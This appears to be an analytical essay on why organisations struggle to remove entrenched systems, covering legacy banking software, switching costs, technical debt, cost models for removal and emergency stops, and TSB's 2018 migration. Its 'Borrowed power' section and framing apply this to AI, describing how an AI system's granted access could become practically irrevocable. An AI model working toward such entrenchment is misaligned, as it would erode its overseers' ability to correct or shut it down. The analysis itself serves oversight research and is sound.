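# Systems that organisations cannot practically switch off, and what they predict about AI

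## The right to remove a system and the ability to do it

A regional bank keeps its customers' accounts on software that it bought decades ago and has altered many times since. The bank owns the software and the computer it runs on. No law or contract requires it to keep using either, and the directors could vote to stop at any meeting. They have discussed replacing the system several times but have put it off each time, because nobody at the bank can promise that the balances would be correct afterwards, and a bank that loses track of its customers' money for a week could fail.

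The bank is imaginary, but information systems researchers describe the same problem. In *Caught in between*, Rinta-Kahila (2018) argues that old systems persist because replacing them carries severe economic and operational risks.

The *formal right of removal* is the legal or contractual authority to stop using a system. The *practical ability to remove* it is the ability to use that authority at a cost and risk the organisation will accept. *Entrenchment* is the state in which the organisation still has the right but has largely lost the ability. The *removal cost* is everything the organisation spends or loses in getting rid of the system: the replacement, the transfer of data, retraining, disruption and the risk that the attempt fails. For the imaginary bank, the risk of failure, which does not appear on any supplier's invoice, outweighs all the rest.

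An organisation's practical ability to remove a system is a matter of degree and depends on who is judging. A large bank can easily afford a replacement that would ruin a small credit union. Directors may accept a risk they once refused if their supplier goes bankrupt. Entrenchment is hard to observe because an entrenched system can still be physically removed. From outside, an organisation that could remove a system but prefers to keep it looks much like one that wants to remove it but is afraid to.

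How does an organisation that keeps the right to remove a system lose the ability to do it? How often does this happen, and why do some organisations still manage to remove their systems? How far can anyone reason from bank software and factory controllers to artificial intelligence?

### Old systems and what they run on

A *legacy system* is an old system that still does essential work and is hard to change or replace. Official definitions differ from this one and from each other. The British government's *Updated Definition of Legacy IT*, revised in August 2026, defines a system as legacy, regardless of age, if its continued use creates a persistent, unacceptable burden or risk and the organisation can no longer support or secure it effectively or economically. A system qualifies if it crosses the threshold on any one of seven criteria, which include the end of the maker's support, a shortage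 of people who understand the system, and reliance on another legacy system.

American federal agencies have no common definition of a legacy system, according to *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. NASA considers a system's obsolescence, running costs, security and importance to the agency's mission. The Department of Defense calls a system legacy when it is due to be retired within three years. Some agencies have no standard definition and leave the matter to their component offices.

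These differences affect any count of entrenched systems. Under the Pentagon's rule, a system that nobody dares to schedule for retirement is not legacy. A forty-year-old system with a sound support contract and enough skilled staff might meet none of the seven British criteria for legacy, even if its owner cannot replace it.

Many legacy systems run on *mainframes*, large central computers that process huge numbers of routine transactions, such as card payments or tax records, with very little interruption. Manufacturers still sell new mainframes, and these can usually run programs written decades ago, so a bank may be running a very old program on a recent machine. Much of that older code is in *COBOL* (Common Business Oriented Language), a programming language from around 1960. Its commands resemble English sentences, and it suits the sorting, adding and printing of business records. COBOL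 can be reliable, but people who know it are hard to find. GAO lists two Treasury systems, 59 and 51 years old, that run on COBOL and assembly code (instructions written close to the machine's own), and reports that fewer and fewer people have the skills to support these languages.

A *core banking system* is the software that holds a bank's accounts and posts its transactions. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's *Core Banking Systems and Options for Modernization*, many institutions still use cores up to 40 years old on mainframe hardware. Years of patches and custom changes have tangled their parts together, and payment processing and other services often depend on these cores.

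*Industrial control systems* are the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as power generation, manufacturing and rail transport. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applies the term both to networks that supervise equipment spread over a wide area and to small controllers that run a process on one site.

*Vendor lock-in* is dependence on one supplier because moving to another costs more than staying. Small American banks are an example, since most of them buy their core processing from an outside company. *Market Structure of Core Banking Services Providers* (Alcazar, Baird and colleagues, 2024) describes a market dominated by three companies and suggests that this may make it hard for banks to switch. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, talked with a number of community banks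 before it issued its *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks' Engagement With Core Service Providers* (2025). The bankers complained of termination costs, limits on moving to another core, lengthening contracts, and fees for access to their own data. Some also said that a rival supplier may cover part of the termination fee to win their business. These conversations were informal, so they give a good idea of what lock-in involves but don't reliably show how widespread it is.

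Lock-in and entrenchment can occur together, but each can also exist without the other. A bank that wrote its own core software in 1985 isn't tied to a software supplier, but it may find its system harder to remove than a bank that rents its software would. A firm can also be bound by contract to the supplier of something it could stop using tomorrow without harm.

### Swap, withdrawal of function, emergency stop

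"Switching off" a system can mean several different acts, and an organisation may be able to do one but not another. One is a *swap*, which means replacing a product with another that does the same job. For example, a café owner can send back a card reader and have another company's reader on the counter within the week, and the café then works as it did before.

Suppose instead that the owner stops taking cards. This is *withdrawal of function*, which means that a job is no longer automated, so either people do it or nobody does. In a town where hardly anyone carries cash, this would close the café, even though the card reader itself is very easy to replace.

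Now suppose the owner discovers during a busy Saturday lunch that somebody is stealing card numbers through the reader, so she unplugs it. This is an *emergency stop*, which means switching a system off at once, before any replacement is ready. Whether the café can keep serving customers that afternoon depends on its *fallback*, a tested way to keep the work going while the system is off. Here that would be a drawer with change in it and a barista who has handled cash recently.

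For a bank, a swap is a much larger undertaking. It depends on the *cutover*, when live work moves from the old system to the new one, and even a successful cutover may not finish the job. Rannisto, Penttinen and Rinta-Kahila (2025), in *Stuck in the Middle*, studied an organisation that deployed new business-intelligence software (programs that turn a company's data into reports) and then failed to get rid of the old software. Researchers call getting rid of the old system "discontinuance". Mehrizi, Modol and Nezhad (2019), in *Intensifying to cease*, examined it at four software companies that were replacing the operating system under their products. They treat it as a long process, some phases of which reinforce the old system. The companies at times had to strengthen their commitment to the system they were abandoning, because losing it too early would have wrecked the move. For much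 of the process, there is therefore no clear yes-or-no answer to whether a company has removed the old system.

Withdrawal of function depends on people being able to take over the work, and they may no longer have the skill. *Skill erosion* is the loss of people's ability to do a task that a machine has been doing for them. There may also be too few people. A bank that has used computers to grow to a million accounts could not go back to paper ledgers even if every clerk remembered how to keep one, because it would never find enough clerks. Competition among suppliers makes a swap cheaper but does not help with either problem, and may make both worse, since few people keep practising a job that a dozen firms will automate at a low price.

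An emergency stop in a plant is often difficult for physical reasons. A conveyor belt halts when its controller does, but a chemical reaction may continue, and someone or something must keep controlling it. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), which covers industrial controls and other systems that act on the physical world, warns of risks to human life and serious damage to the environment. It advises designers to let a system step down in stages, from full automation, to emergency operation in which the operators do more, to manual operation with no automation. Designing a plant this way doesn't guarantee that its night shift could run it by hand, and a practice run is the best way to find out.

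One of these acts can be easy when another is hard. A factory line may stop safely in seconds but take years to re-equip. A bank can survive some hours without its core system but could hardly go a month without it. An emergency stop that goes on long enough becomes a withdrawal of function, even if nobody chose to withdraw it.

### Who holds the switch

The café owner makes every decision about her card reader. With a larger system, the organisation that uses it, its supplier and the state each hold part of that authority.

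The user organisation can end its use, often after a period of notice and sometimes for a fee. The supplier can stop supporting the product or, if the system runs on the supplier's own machines, cut off the service. It may also control the data. The Kansas City Fed points out that contracts often leave it unclear whether the bank or its supplier owns the customer data, and that a bank faces a sizeable cost if it leaves a supplier that owns the data. The state can ban a product or order organisations to remove it, but it can also require the operator of an essential service to keep that service running.

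The party with the right to remove a system is therefore not always the party that pays for removal. A ministry that orders a telephone company to tear out equipment does not have to keep the company's network running afterwards. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that grew out of a meeting at the British Foreign Office, raises the same difficulty when discussing dependence. A shutdown would damage things that people value, which gives those people a reason to oppose it. Anyone who claims that a system can always be unplugged ought to be able to say who would unplug it.

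### Borrowed power

This distinction matters for AI because an AI system acts through access that people grant it, such as accounts, spending authority or control of equipment. The system's power is borrowed as long as people can revoke that access. If revoking it becomes too disruptive, the system may hold the access almost as if it owned it, although nobody formally gave it up. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, in general terms and without data, that an organisation may keep its legal authority and physical access but find it increasingly hard to intervene because it lacks a workable alternative. They do not think this is inevitable, since fallback systems and retained expertise can make stopping less disruptive. Older computer systems provide a record against which to check the idea. They are useful partly because they have no aims of their own,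 so resistance from the systems cannot explain why organisations have kept them.

### What the evidence can show

The evidence on what happens when organisations remove a central system is indirect, because nobody has run a randomised experiment. Each kind of evidence suits a different part of the question.

Reports on individual banks show in detail how a system is removed, where the process goes wrong and what it costs. They are a poor guide to how often removals fail, succeed or are abandoned. A failed cutover that locks customers out of their accounts attracts an inquiry, and a supplier may advertise a smooth one, but a bank that drops the idea at a board meeting may leave no public record.

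Audits come closer to a count, but they cover only what an auditor can observe. GAO asked 24 agencies to name the three legacy systems most in need of modernisation, scored the 69 systems they named on 16 attributes such as age, vendor support and operating cost, and selected the 11 with the highest scores. A list of the worst cases cannot give a rate for the whole government, and GAO describes the extent of federal legacy IT as unknown. A system's age or programming language also does not show whether its owner has ever wanted to remove it. Surveys can collect that information directly from owners, but they rely on what the owners report.

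Engineering records from plants and railways can show how long controllers stay in service and what happens when they stop. These records are most relevant to the emergency stop. Because stopping a controller in these settings can injure people, the records may overstate how hard it is to switch off a system in an office that would lose only time and money.

Removals ordered by governments are the nearest thing to an experiment. They force even organisations that would have kept a system to try to remove it, so the results depend less on which organisations felt ready. But an order against one supplier's product usually allows another product to do the same job. It therefore tests whether organisations can replace the product, and provides little evidence about whether they could manage without its function.

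The best evidence on withdrawal comes from studies of how people perform after automation is removed. These studies mostly measure individuals, but an institution can lose a skill even if nobody forgets it, because the people who have it retire and their successors never learn it.

The only direct evidence about whether organisations can remove AI systems comes from systems already in use, and it covers a short period. Other software, staff habits and whole departments had decades to develop around core banking systems. If a firm can easily drop an AI model after a year or two, that is weak evidence that it could drop one it had organised its work around for twenty years.

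## Theory: how removal becomes too expensive

Long before forty-year-old bank software became a concern, economists studied why customers stay with suppliers that have fallen behind, and why most keyboards still use the QWERTY layout from the 1870s. Their answers explain much about computer systems, but economists disagree about whether customers who cannot leave a supplier have lost anything.

### Switching costs

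A *switching cost* is what a customer spends or gives up by changing supplier, even if the old and new products are equally good. In the 1980s the economist Paul Klemperer distinguished the trouble of closing one account and opening another from the effort of learning a new product, and from costs that suppliers create deliberately, for example through loyalty schemes. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) surveys these costs alongside *network effects*, which make a product more useful to each customer as more people use it.

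Switching costs stop customers from moving when a better supplier comes along, and give the existing supplier market power over those customers. Suppliers anticipate this power, so they compete for it before customers are locked in, using introductory offers and very low opening prices, as Farrell and Klemperer (2007) explain in *Coordination and Lock-In*.

Suppose a supplier spends $1 million a year to provide a bank's software, and the bank would have to spend $3 million to change supplier. In the second year the supplier can charge almost $4 million, because even a rival selling at cost would leave the bank paying $1 million for the software and $3 million for the move. But if several suppliers foresee this, they will compete for the bank at the start, and the winner may have to provide the first year's software free and pay the bank $2 million. The bank then pays a net $2 million over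 the two years, which is what the software costs to provide.

So a customer can face a high switching cost and still get a fair price over the life of the contract. In practice customers often do worse, because they may not foresee the later price and few suppliers will pay a customer to sign. A bank's needs also change over twenty years in ways that no opening discount could have covered, and by then the directors who benefited from the discount have retired. Farrell and Klemperer accept that competition for new customers can sometimes replace competition for existing ones, but they think incompatible products more often weaken competition overall.

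### Specialised investments and hold-up

The economist Oliver Williamson studied investments that are worth much less outside one relationship. A buyer can choose among many suppliers before signing a contract, but once the two sides start adapting to each other, the buyer would struggle to replace the supplier it chose. Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation".

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) worked out what one side can take from the other once this has happened. In their example, a printer installs a press and rents it to a publisher for $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day, and the remaining $4,000 pays for the press itself. The next-best customer would pay only $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can cut the rent to about $3,500, and the printer will do better to accept than to switch customers. The publisher gains $2,000 a day by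 *hold-up*, which means using the other side's specialised investment to force worse terms on it. A printer who expects this will not buy the press without some protection, such as a long contract or joint ownership.

The customer of a core banking system is often more exposed than the supplier. A bank trains its staff on the supplier's screens, writes hundreds of reports around the supplier's data format and adjusts its procedures to fit. Little of this work would be useful with a rival's product. At renewal, the supplier can raise its price by almost as much as it would cost the bank to redo the work. A long fixed-price contract protects the bank from this for a while, but it also keeps the bank from leaving. This makes it harder to interpret the lengthening contracts that community bankers complained about to the OCC.

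A bank that wrote its own software has no supplier that can exploit it, but it may rely on two or three employees who understand the code. If they retire and return as consultants, they are well placed to charge high fees.

It is less clear how often hold-ups happen. The best-known example in Klein, Crawford and Alchian's article is Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors under a ten-year contract from 1919. In their account, Fisher exploited the contract until General Motors bought the company outright. Ronald Coase and others later examined the records and disputed that Fisher had exploited it. A software supplier with thousands of customers also has to consider what the others will conclude if it publicly exploits one of them.

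### Increasing returns and the QWERTY dispute

W. Brian Arthur (1989) showed how a whole market can become stuck with one technology. Suppose half of all buyers prefer technology A and half prefer B. This preference is worth 10 points to each buyer, and every earlier buyer of a technology adds 1 point to its value. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order. As long as neither technology leads by more than 10 buyers, everyone buys the one they prefer. If a chance run of buyers who prefer B pushes its lead to 11, B becomes worth more even to those who prefer A, and every later buyer chooses it.

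A technology has what economists call *increasing returns* when adopting it becomes more worthwhile as more people adopt it. Arthur proved that when such technologies compete, every new buyer eventually chooses the same one, that small early accidents can decide which one, and that it may have less potential than a rival.

Paul David (1985) gave the QWERTY keyboard as a real example. Offices bought QWERTY typewriters because typists knew the layout, and typists learned the layout because offices had the machines. August Dvorak's rival layout from the 1930s never displaced QWERTY, although David cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on Dvorak's layout paid for itself within about ten days. Manufacturers could have changed the machines fairly cheaply, but the typists' training was expensive, and it was spread across thousands of people whom nobody could order to change together.

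Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) re-examined the evidence that the Dvorak keyboard layout was better than QWERTY and found it poor. The Navy study had compared its groups of typists badly, and Dvorak himself, who held a patent on the layout, appeared to have been involved in it. A better-controlled government test in 1956 found no advantage that would justify retraining. In a later article, they set out what would make lock-in harmful. An early choice may persist and do no harm. It may also turn out badly when nobody could have known better at the time, which is unlucky but not a market failure. Liebowitz and Margolis are troubled by a third case, in which people stay with a worse option although they know of a better one and could feasibly switch to it. They argue that such cases are rare, because anyone who owns a much better product can profit from paying people to switch.

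The criticism of the keyboard story is convincing, and it implies that keeping an old system is not always a mistake for an organisation. If replacing a system would cost $200 million and save $150 million, the owner is right to keep it, even if it is badly designed.

But entrenchment, as defined here, does not require anyone to have made a mistake. The owner with the $200 million problem has acted sensibly throughout and still cannot remove the system at a cost it will accept, which matters a great deal if the system later turns out to be dangerous. The remedy Liebowitz and Margolis rely on is also weaker here, because a rival supplier can pay a bank's termination fee but cannot easily take over the risk of a failed cutover.

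A single organisation also differs from Arthur's market in that its board can order everyone to switch systems on the same day, which avoids the coordination problem that scattered typists faced. But a system still becomes more useful, and harder to give up, the longer the same people use it.

### Increasing returns inside one organisation

Mehrizi and colleagues apply Arthur's idea to the old systems of the four software companies they studied. They draw on earlier research to list five *self-reinforcing mechanisms*, processes in which each round strengthens the next.

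A hypothetical order clerk at a factory can illustrate how a system becomes hard to replace. After a year she no longer notices the details of the order system, and with a new one she would have to think about such details again. She also keeps learning shortcuts that make her faster on the old system. Her colleagues in other departments accept it as the proper way to place an order, which leads newcomers to accept it too. The company buys printers, reports and training that work better with this system than with any other. And because everyone follows the same routine, they rarely have to discuss who does what.

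Each of these is a benefit, and a company would be foolish to avoid them. They add to the cost of removal only when the company wants to leave. A new product may be better than the old one was on its first day and still compare poorly with the old one now that the company has built up years of practice and equipment around it.

The four companies also show that the same technical problem can be harder for one owner than for another, depending partly on how free the owner is to disappoint its clients. The smallest company had around 10 clients and one separate product. The two largest had about 1,000 and 900 clients, and each had ten core products with many others attached. One of these two had enough bargaining power to end support for old products and move what remained to about twenty spin-off firms. The other routinely granted its clients' requests, and Mehrizi and colleagues describe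 its commitments to the old system as unavoidable.

### How a half-finished replacement makes the next one harder

The mechanisms so far build up while an organisation leaves its system alone. Trying to replace the system and stopping halfway can make removal even more expensive. The reason involves *technical debt*, which *Future maintenance obligations associated with information systems* (Penttinen and Ruissalo, 2025) defines as the future maintenance that systems will require, usually because somebody took a shortcut when building them. The shortcut saves time at first but makes later changes slower and riskier. Technical debt includes badly written code, missing tests and missing documentation. The kind that matters most here is *architecture debt*, which comes from the way systems connect to each other.

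Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and Lyytinen (2023), in *Getting Trapped in Technical Debt*, studied a global company's manufacturing site. The company was introducing commercial off-the-shelf software, which is standard software sold to many customers. The site's part in this programme was to replace older systems that its production depended on, and it struggled to do so.

The researchers followed how the site balanced three aims. It wanted the new things modern software would let it do, which they call *digital options*. It had to overcome *social inertia*, the tendency of people and departments to carry on as before. And it had to control its technical debt. These aims conflict. For example, managers meet less resistance if they let staff keep a familiar old screen, but somebody then has to write a link between that screen and the new software.

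From the case the researchers built a model of *feedback loops*, chains of cause and effect that return to where they started. Some loops amplify a change and others dampen it. The amplifying loop that matters most for removal runs roughly like this:

1. People and other programs depend on the old system, so the organisation cannot withdraw all of it at once.
2. The organisation installs the new system for part of the work and leaves the old one running for the rest.
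3. Staff connect the two so that work can continue, and some of these connections create dependencies that few people know about.
4. The next attempt to withdraw the old system now has to deal with the original dependencies and the new ones, so it costs more and is more likely to break something.
5. Managers respond by withdrawing less than they had planned, which takes the organisation back to the second step with more connections than before.

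Suppose the site moves purchasing to the new software but leaves production planning on the old system. A technician writes a small program that copies stock levels from one to the other each night. A year later the quality department starts using the copied file for its reports, without telling him. When the company tries again to remove the old system, its project plan lists the nightly copy but not the quality department's use of the file, and the department finds out when its reports stop.

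The model covers both the site and the global company, because changes at one level cause changes at the other. For example, headquarters might update the standard software and break the site's nightly copy. The site's staff would then patch the copy and ask headquarters to test future updates against it. Updates would take longer, the new software would fall behind what the site needs, and the staff would have another reason to keep the old system. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and Lyytinen conclude that such loops gradually lock an organisation into a "debt-constrained state" unless someone deals with them. If managers respond to rising maintenance bills by paying to untangle the connections, the debt can shrink again.

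Rinta-Kahila's dissertation, *Pulling the plug* (2018), includes an organisation for which getting rid of an old system "proved insurmountable", leaving it caught between two architectures. *A Domino Effect* (Mäki, Penttinen and Rinta-Kahila, 2023) traces how different types of debt at a large manufacturing firm added to one another, and identifies architecture debt as "the root of all evil". In the business-intelligence case, Rannisto and colleagues found that off-the-shelf products created another obstacle because the organisation lacked control over external systems. A company that wrote its own software could have rewritten both ends of a connection.

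These studies come from overlapping research teams, who looked closely at a handful of organisations in difficulty. They are good evidence that the loop exists and show fairly well how it works, but case reports cannot show how common it is.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how these mechanisms combine. All its numbers are illustrative.

Let *c* be the yearly cost of keeping the old system, over and above what its replacement would cost to run. Let *r* be the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which the organisation values money later less than money now. If the system would otherwise run forever, ending the cost *c* is worth *c/r* today. Let *K(t)* be the removal cost in year *t*. The organisation should remove the system if

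*c/r > K(t)*.

Suppose that *c* is $10 million and *r* is 5%. Removal is then worth 10/0.05, or $200 million. Suppose also that removal would cost $60 million today and that this cost grows by 15% a year, as staff build more reports and connections around the system. In year *t*, removal would cost $60 × 1.15^*t* million.

| Year | Removal cost ($ million) | Gain from removing in that year ($ million) |
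|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 140 |
| 3 | 91 | 109 |
| 5 | 121 | 79 |
| 8 | 184 | 16 |
| 9 | 211 | −11 |

The removal cost reaches $200 million after about 8.6 years, and from then on removal no longer pays. The system still works as it did the year before, and the organisation has the same legal rights. If the directors had removed the system at the start, the organisation would have gained $140 million, but no single year's delay looked disastrous.

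This calculation assumes that the organisation values savings into the distant future. A manager who expects to change jobs in three years may count only three years of savings, which come to $30 million before discounting. Removal costs $60 million even on the first day, so this manager would not remove the system then, and the comparison gets worse each year. A successor with the same horizon will reach the same conclusion. So a system that the organisation ought to remove can become one it cannot afford to remove, without anyone having made an error by their own standards.

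The $60 million includes the risk of failure. It might consist of $40 million for the replacement and $20 million for a 2% chance of a botched cutover that costs $1 billion. If a half-finished earlier attempt has raised that chance to 4%, *K* rises to $80 million even though no supplier has raised its price. This figure still understates the problem for an organisation that could not survive the $1 billion loss, because a botched cutover would bring the full loss, not the average. The disastrous cutover at the British bank TSB in 2018 made this danger clear to directors elsewhere. *Impediments to Information Systems Replacement* (Furneaux and Wade, 2017) also treats such risks as central to why organisations keep systems that they know are obsolete, drawing on a psychological theory of how people respond to threats.

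The same arithmetic limits hold-up. Suppose the organisation rents a system that is as good as its rivals, and that leaving would cost $200 million. At a discount rate of 5%, paying an extra $10 million a year forever is equivalent to paying $200 million now, so the supplier can overcharge by up to *rK*, or $10 million a year, before the customer does better to leave. If the system already costs $4 million a year more than a rival would, the supplier can add only another $6 million. Every further $20 million of removal cost lets the supplier charge up to $1 million a year more, which gives it a reason to make data hard to export.

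### Stopping at once

In an emergency, the owner has to decide whether to stop the system before a replacement is ready. That decision depends on how much each day without the system costs, how many days the stop will last, and how much harm it will prevent, rather than on how years of savings compare with the price of a replacement.

Suppose that being without a system costs an organisation $20 million a day, and that it would take 30 days to make the system safe or find another way to do the work. Stopping the system then costs $600 million. If the system has a 10% chance of causing serious harm if it keeps running, stopping it is worth the cost only if that harm would exceed $6 billion, because 10% of $6 billion is $600 million. To justify stopping the system over a $1 billion harm, the owner would need to think that harm at least 60% likely.

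With such a threshold, a careful owner may leave a system running while believing that it has a one-in-ten chance of causing a $5 billion disaster. The owner will also have to decide quickly and with poor information, weighing the certain cost of stopping the system against an uncertain harm.

A manual fallback changes the result more than anything else in the calculation. If people can do enough of the work by hand to cut the daily loss to $2 million, the stop costs $60 million and is justified once the harm exceeds $600 million. This depends on staff who still know how to do the work, and their skills may have eroded. Shortening the stop to three days, at the full daily loss of $20 million, would also reduce the cost to $60 million.

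The case for stopping would be weaker in many real decisions than in this calculation, which assumes that stopping the system prevents all of the harm. If it prevented only half, the threshold would double to $12 billion. The calculation also counts harm to everybody. An owner that bore only a tenth of the harm and considered only its own losses would not stop the system until the total harm exceeded $60 billion. The state may then have to order the stop, since it is the party with a reason to count the harm to customers and strangers.

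### What the model leaves out

The removal cost in the worked example only rises. In practice, better tools for moving data or a new supplier with a compatible product can lower it, so it may be better to wait even when removal is already worthwhile. With the starting numbers, the organisation can pay $60 million to remove the system today, or spend $10 million to keep it for another year and then remove it. Waiting is cheaper if the expected removal cost next year is below $53 million.

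The assumption that the cost of removal grows steadily at 15% a year is also too simple. After forty years at that rate, removal would cost about $16 billion, and long before then the organisation would do better to build a new business beside the old one and move its customers across. The yearly cost of keeping the system may also grow, as skilled staff become scarce and suppliers charge more for support. If *c* rises by 2% a year, removal stops paying after about 14 years instead of 8.6.

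More seriously, the expression *c/r* leaves out breakdown and treats the old system as though it could run forever. Its supplier may go bankrupt, its last expert may die, or somebody may discover a security hole that nobody can close. The organisation must then remove the system whatever the cost, so its earlier choice was only about when to remove it.

In year 9 of the example, removal costs $211 million and saves only $200 million, so the rule is to keep the system. The result reverses if the system is certain to fail in year 15, when removal will cost $488 million. Valued in year 9, six more years of running costs and the forced removal come to about $415 million, so directors who keep the system to avoid paying $211 million commit the organisation to paying nearly twice as much.

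## Case reports: banks leaving their core systems

TSB in Britain and Commonwealth Bank in Australia have both replaced their core banking systems. TSB's move went so badly that two regulators investigated it, and their findings include figures for the botched switch. Commonwealth Bank completed its replacement at almost twice the original budget, and has since replaced its core again.

### What the core does

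A bank's core system keeps the official record of what the bank owes each customer and what each customer owes the bank. When a customer spends £20 in a shop, the system confirms that she has the money and deducts it from her balance. Overnight it may add interest, take fees and total the day's entries for the bank's own accounts.

Almost every other system in the bank needs that record. The mobile app reads it to show a balance, a cash machine checks it before paying out, and the finance department takes figures from it for reports to regulators. Each connection requires the core to supply particular data in a particular format. A new core could stop the cash machines by sending dates in a different order, even if it were better in every other way.

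### Rules that nobody wrote down

Suppose a bank took over a small savings institution in 1987 and promised its savers to keep calculating their interest as if a year had 360 days. A programmer added a line of code to do this. A saver with £10,000 at 3% therefore earns £304.17 in a non-leap year instead of £300. The programmer has since retired, the manual doesn't mention the promise, and nobody in the branches now has heard of it. If the bank builds a new core system from the manual, it will underpay each such saver by £4.17 a year, and will probably find out when one of them complains.

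The bank could find the rule by reading the old code, or by running both systems on the same accounts and comparing the balances. A comparison only exposes rules that apply while it is running, so an odd treatment of leap years might stay hidden for three years. Finding a rule also doesn't settle whether to keep it. The extra £4.17 could be a binding promise or a mistake that nobody noticed, and the code looks the same either way. The bank would still have to decide which it was if software translated the old code automatically, as some AI tools now do.

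In Commonwealth Bank's *Core Banking Modernisation* (2011), a presentation from about halfway through the programme, the bank's executives called its old systems their biggest issue. Among the reasons, they listed 40 years of accumulated software and "undocumented applications", and they said that complexity and age were adding to the time needed. The bank avoided part of this problem by cutting its retail products from 16 to 9 and cleaning up more than 500,000 accounts before moving them. When a bank drops a product and closes or converts the accounts, it no longer has to reproduce that product's rules in the new system.

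### One weekend or several years

A bank can move all its customers in a single cutover, usually over a weekend, or in phases. The phases may be divided by product, with savings accounts moving before mortgages, for example, by customer group, or by function, such as the mobile app.

Moving customers in phases limits the damage from a fault and helps the bank find it. Suppose a new system works well until it has a million customers, then becomes very slow. A bank that moves its 5 million customers in groups of 500,000 will discover this with 4 million still on the old system, whereas moving everyone at once would affect all 5 million. A pilot with 2,000 employees and their families would not have revealed the fault in either case.

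In exchange, the bank has to run two cores for the whole period and keep them consistent. A customer whose savings are on the new core and whose mortgage is on the old one expects to see both on one screen, so the bank needs a temporary link between the cores. Links of this kind trapped the manufacturing site that Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and Lyytinen studied, and they could trap a bank that runs out of money or patience halfway.

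A single cutover avoids the long middle period, but the bank may find it very hard to *roll back*, or return to the old system, if the new one fails. Once customers start making payments on the new core, the old one is out of date, and to go back the bank would have to re-enter everything that had happened since. It might manage this after an hour but would struggle after several days.

### TSB's choice

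Lloyds Banking Group turned TSB into a separate bank in June 2014, but TSB kept using Lloyds' computers. The contract allowed this for up to ten years, until July 2024. TSB could leave earlier by migrating to a different platform or through a "carve-out", in which another company would run a copy of Lloyds' platform for it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' soundness, describes these terms in its *Final Notice* (2022), which explains why the PRA fined TSB.

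Lloyds' platform was stable and could support everything a large retail bank offers. But TSB was paying a competitor several hundred million pounds a year for it, according to Computer Weekly, and could not change the platform as cheaply and quickly as it wanted. The PRA also made TSB hold extra capital because it depended on another large bank. An outside adviser recommended the carve-out in December 2014, and in June 2015 TSB's board confirmed that it preferred this route.

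The Spanish bank Sabadell completed its purchase of TSB in July 2015. Sabadell had already moved seven banks it had bought onto its own platform, Proteo. It estimated that moving TSB as well would save about £160 million a year by the third full year after the takeover.

Those seven migrations were a weaker guide to TSB's than they seemed. TSB's board heard in late 2015 that earlier bank migrations had either moved data onto a platform already in use or created a new platform with materially the same functions. TSB needed a heavily altered British version, Proteo4UK, running in new data centres, and would move its customers onto it almost as soon as it was ready. Sabadell's computing subsidiaries, together called SABIS, would build and run it. They had never managed a large number of British subcontractors, and 85 outside firms eventually contributed.

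On 16 December 2015 the board leaned towards migration but kept its right to the carve-out. The minutes record the directors' fear that if they gave up that right and the migration then proved unworkable, the bank would have no computer systems at all. The directors had identified the main danger more than two years before the cutover.

### The missed date

TSB planned to move its customers on 5 November 2017. Its planners had started with the end of 2017 as the deadline and worked backwards, which the regulators call planning "right-to-left". In left-to-right planning, planners estimate how long each task will take and use those estimates to set the date.

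The estimates were hard to make because TSB had not finished describing what it needed. It divided the bank's work into about 150 "dossiers" and compared each with what Proteo could do. By March 2016 it had found 115 differences between the British and Spanish markets, and 296 broader gaps between TSB's needs and the platform, 46 of them critical. The detailed comparison was three months late, partly because nobody had made clear how detailed the documents should be. The board still approved the overall plan that month and kept the November 2017 date. The finished platform needed 221 applications, of which only 69 already existed in Proteo.

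Testing fell behind early, and TSB began running some tests in parallel that it had planned to run one after another. In July 2017 the PRA warned that the growing amount of work left for the final months could tempt the bank to cut corners. On 20 September TSB's executives told the board that they would miss the date. They described the date as "deliberately very ambitious" and admitted that it had been based on very little information.

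Nine days later TSB announced that it would migrate in the first quarter of 2018, although the new plan was unfinished and the board did not see it until 24 October. Both regulators criticised TSB for again planning backwards from the date it wanted, and for not properly investigating why the first plan had slipped. TSB maintained throughout that it would not migrate until it was ready.

TSB did not have to hurry, since its contract with Lloyds let it stay on the platform for another six years. But Sabadell estimated that leaving would save £160 million a year, so each month of delay meant about £13 million in lost savings.

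### One data centre out of two

TSB chose to move most of its customers' data in a single weekend. It gave the Prudential Regulation Authority several reasons, including the cost of a phased move, the difficulty of splitting customers between platforms run by different companies, and a belief that Lloyds would resist moving in phases. It also wanted customers to keep seeing all their accounts together. TSB moved some functions early, including the mobile app and cash machines.

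Proteo4UK ran in two data centres that were both meant to serve customers at the same time, so that if one failed the other could carry on. This arrangement, called "active-active", requires the two centres to stay coordinated. Otherwise a customer might log in through one centre and have her next request go to the other, which has no record of the login.

TSB had planned to test both data centres together under a heavy load. Around the end of February 2018, its technology staff accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one. The proposal was meant to avoid interrupting cash machine services, according to FStech's *TSB publishes damning IT migration review*. TSB had already moved some services onto the equipment it needed for the tests, so its cautious early steps made the final step harder to test.

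The staff regarded this as a technical matter and did not record the decision or take it to the committee responsible. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, concludes in its *Final Notice* (2022) that the full test would probably have found the fault that later made internet and mobile banking intermittently unavailable. The PRA writes only of a lost opportunity to find some of the faults.

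TSB served notice on Lloyds on 10 April 2018, a week before the last tests ended, giving up a right to the carve-out that it could have kept until March 2019. On 18 April the board considered a 972-page memorandum on whether the bank was ready. Lloyds' platform would shut down for TSB very soon after the data moved, and from then on the bank would have no realistic way to return to it.

### The cutover and what it cost

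TSB moved about 5.2 million customers over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data transferred successfully, but many customers could not access it. Internet banking opened on Sunday evening, and TSB took it down at 7 p.m. after about 40 customers reported seeing other people's finances. TSB later found that 440 customers had been affected, typically people who held a power of attorney or a similar link to another customer.

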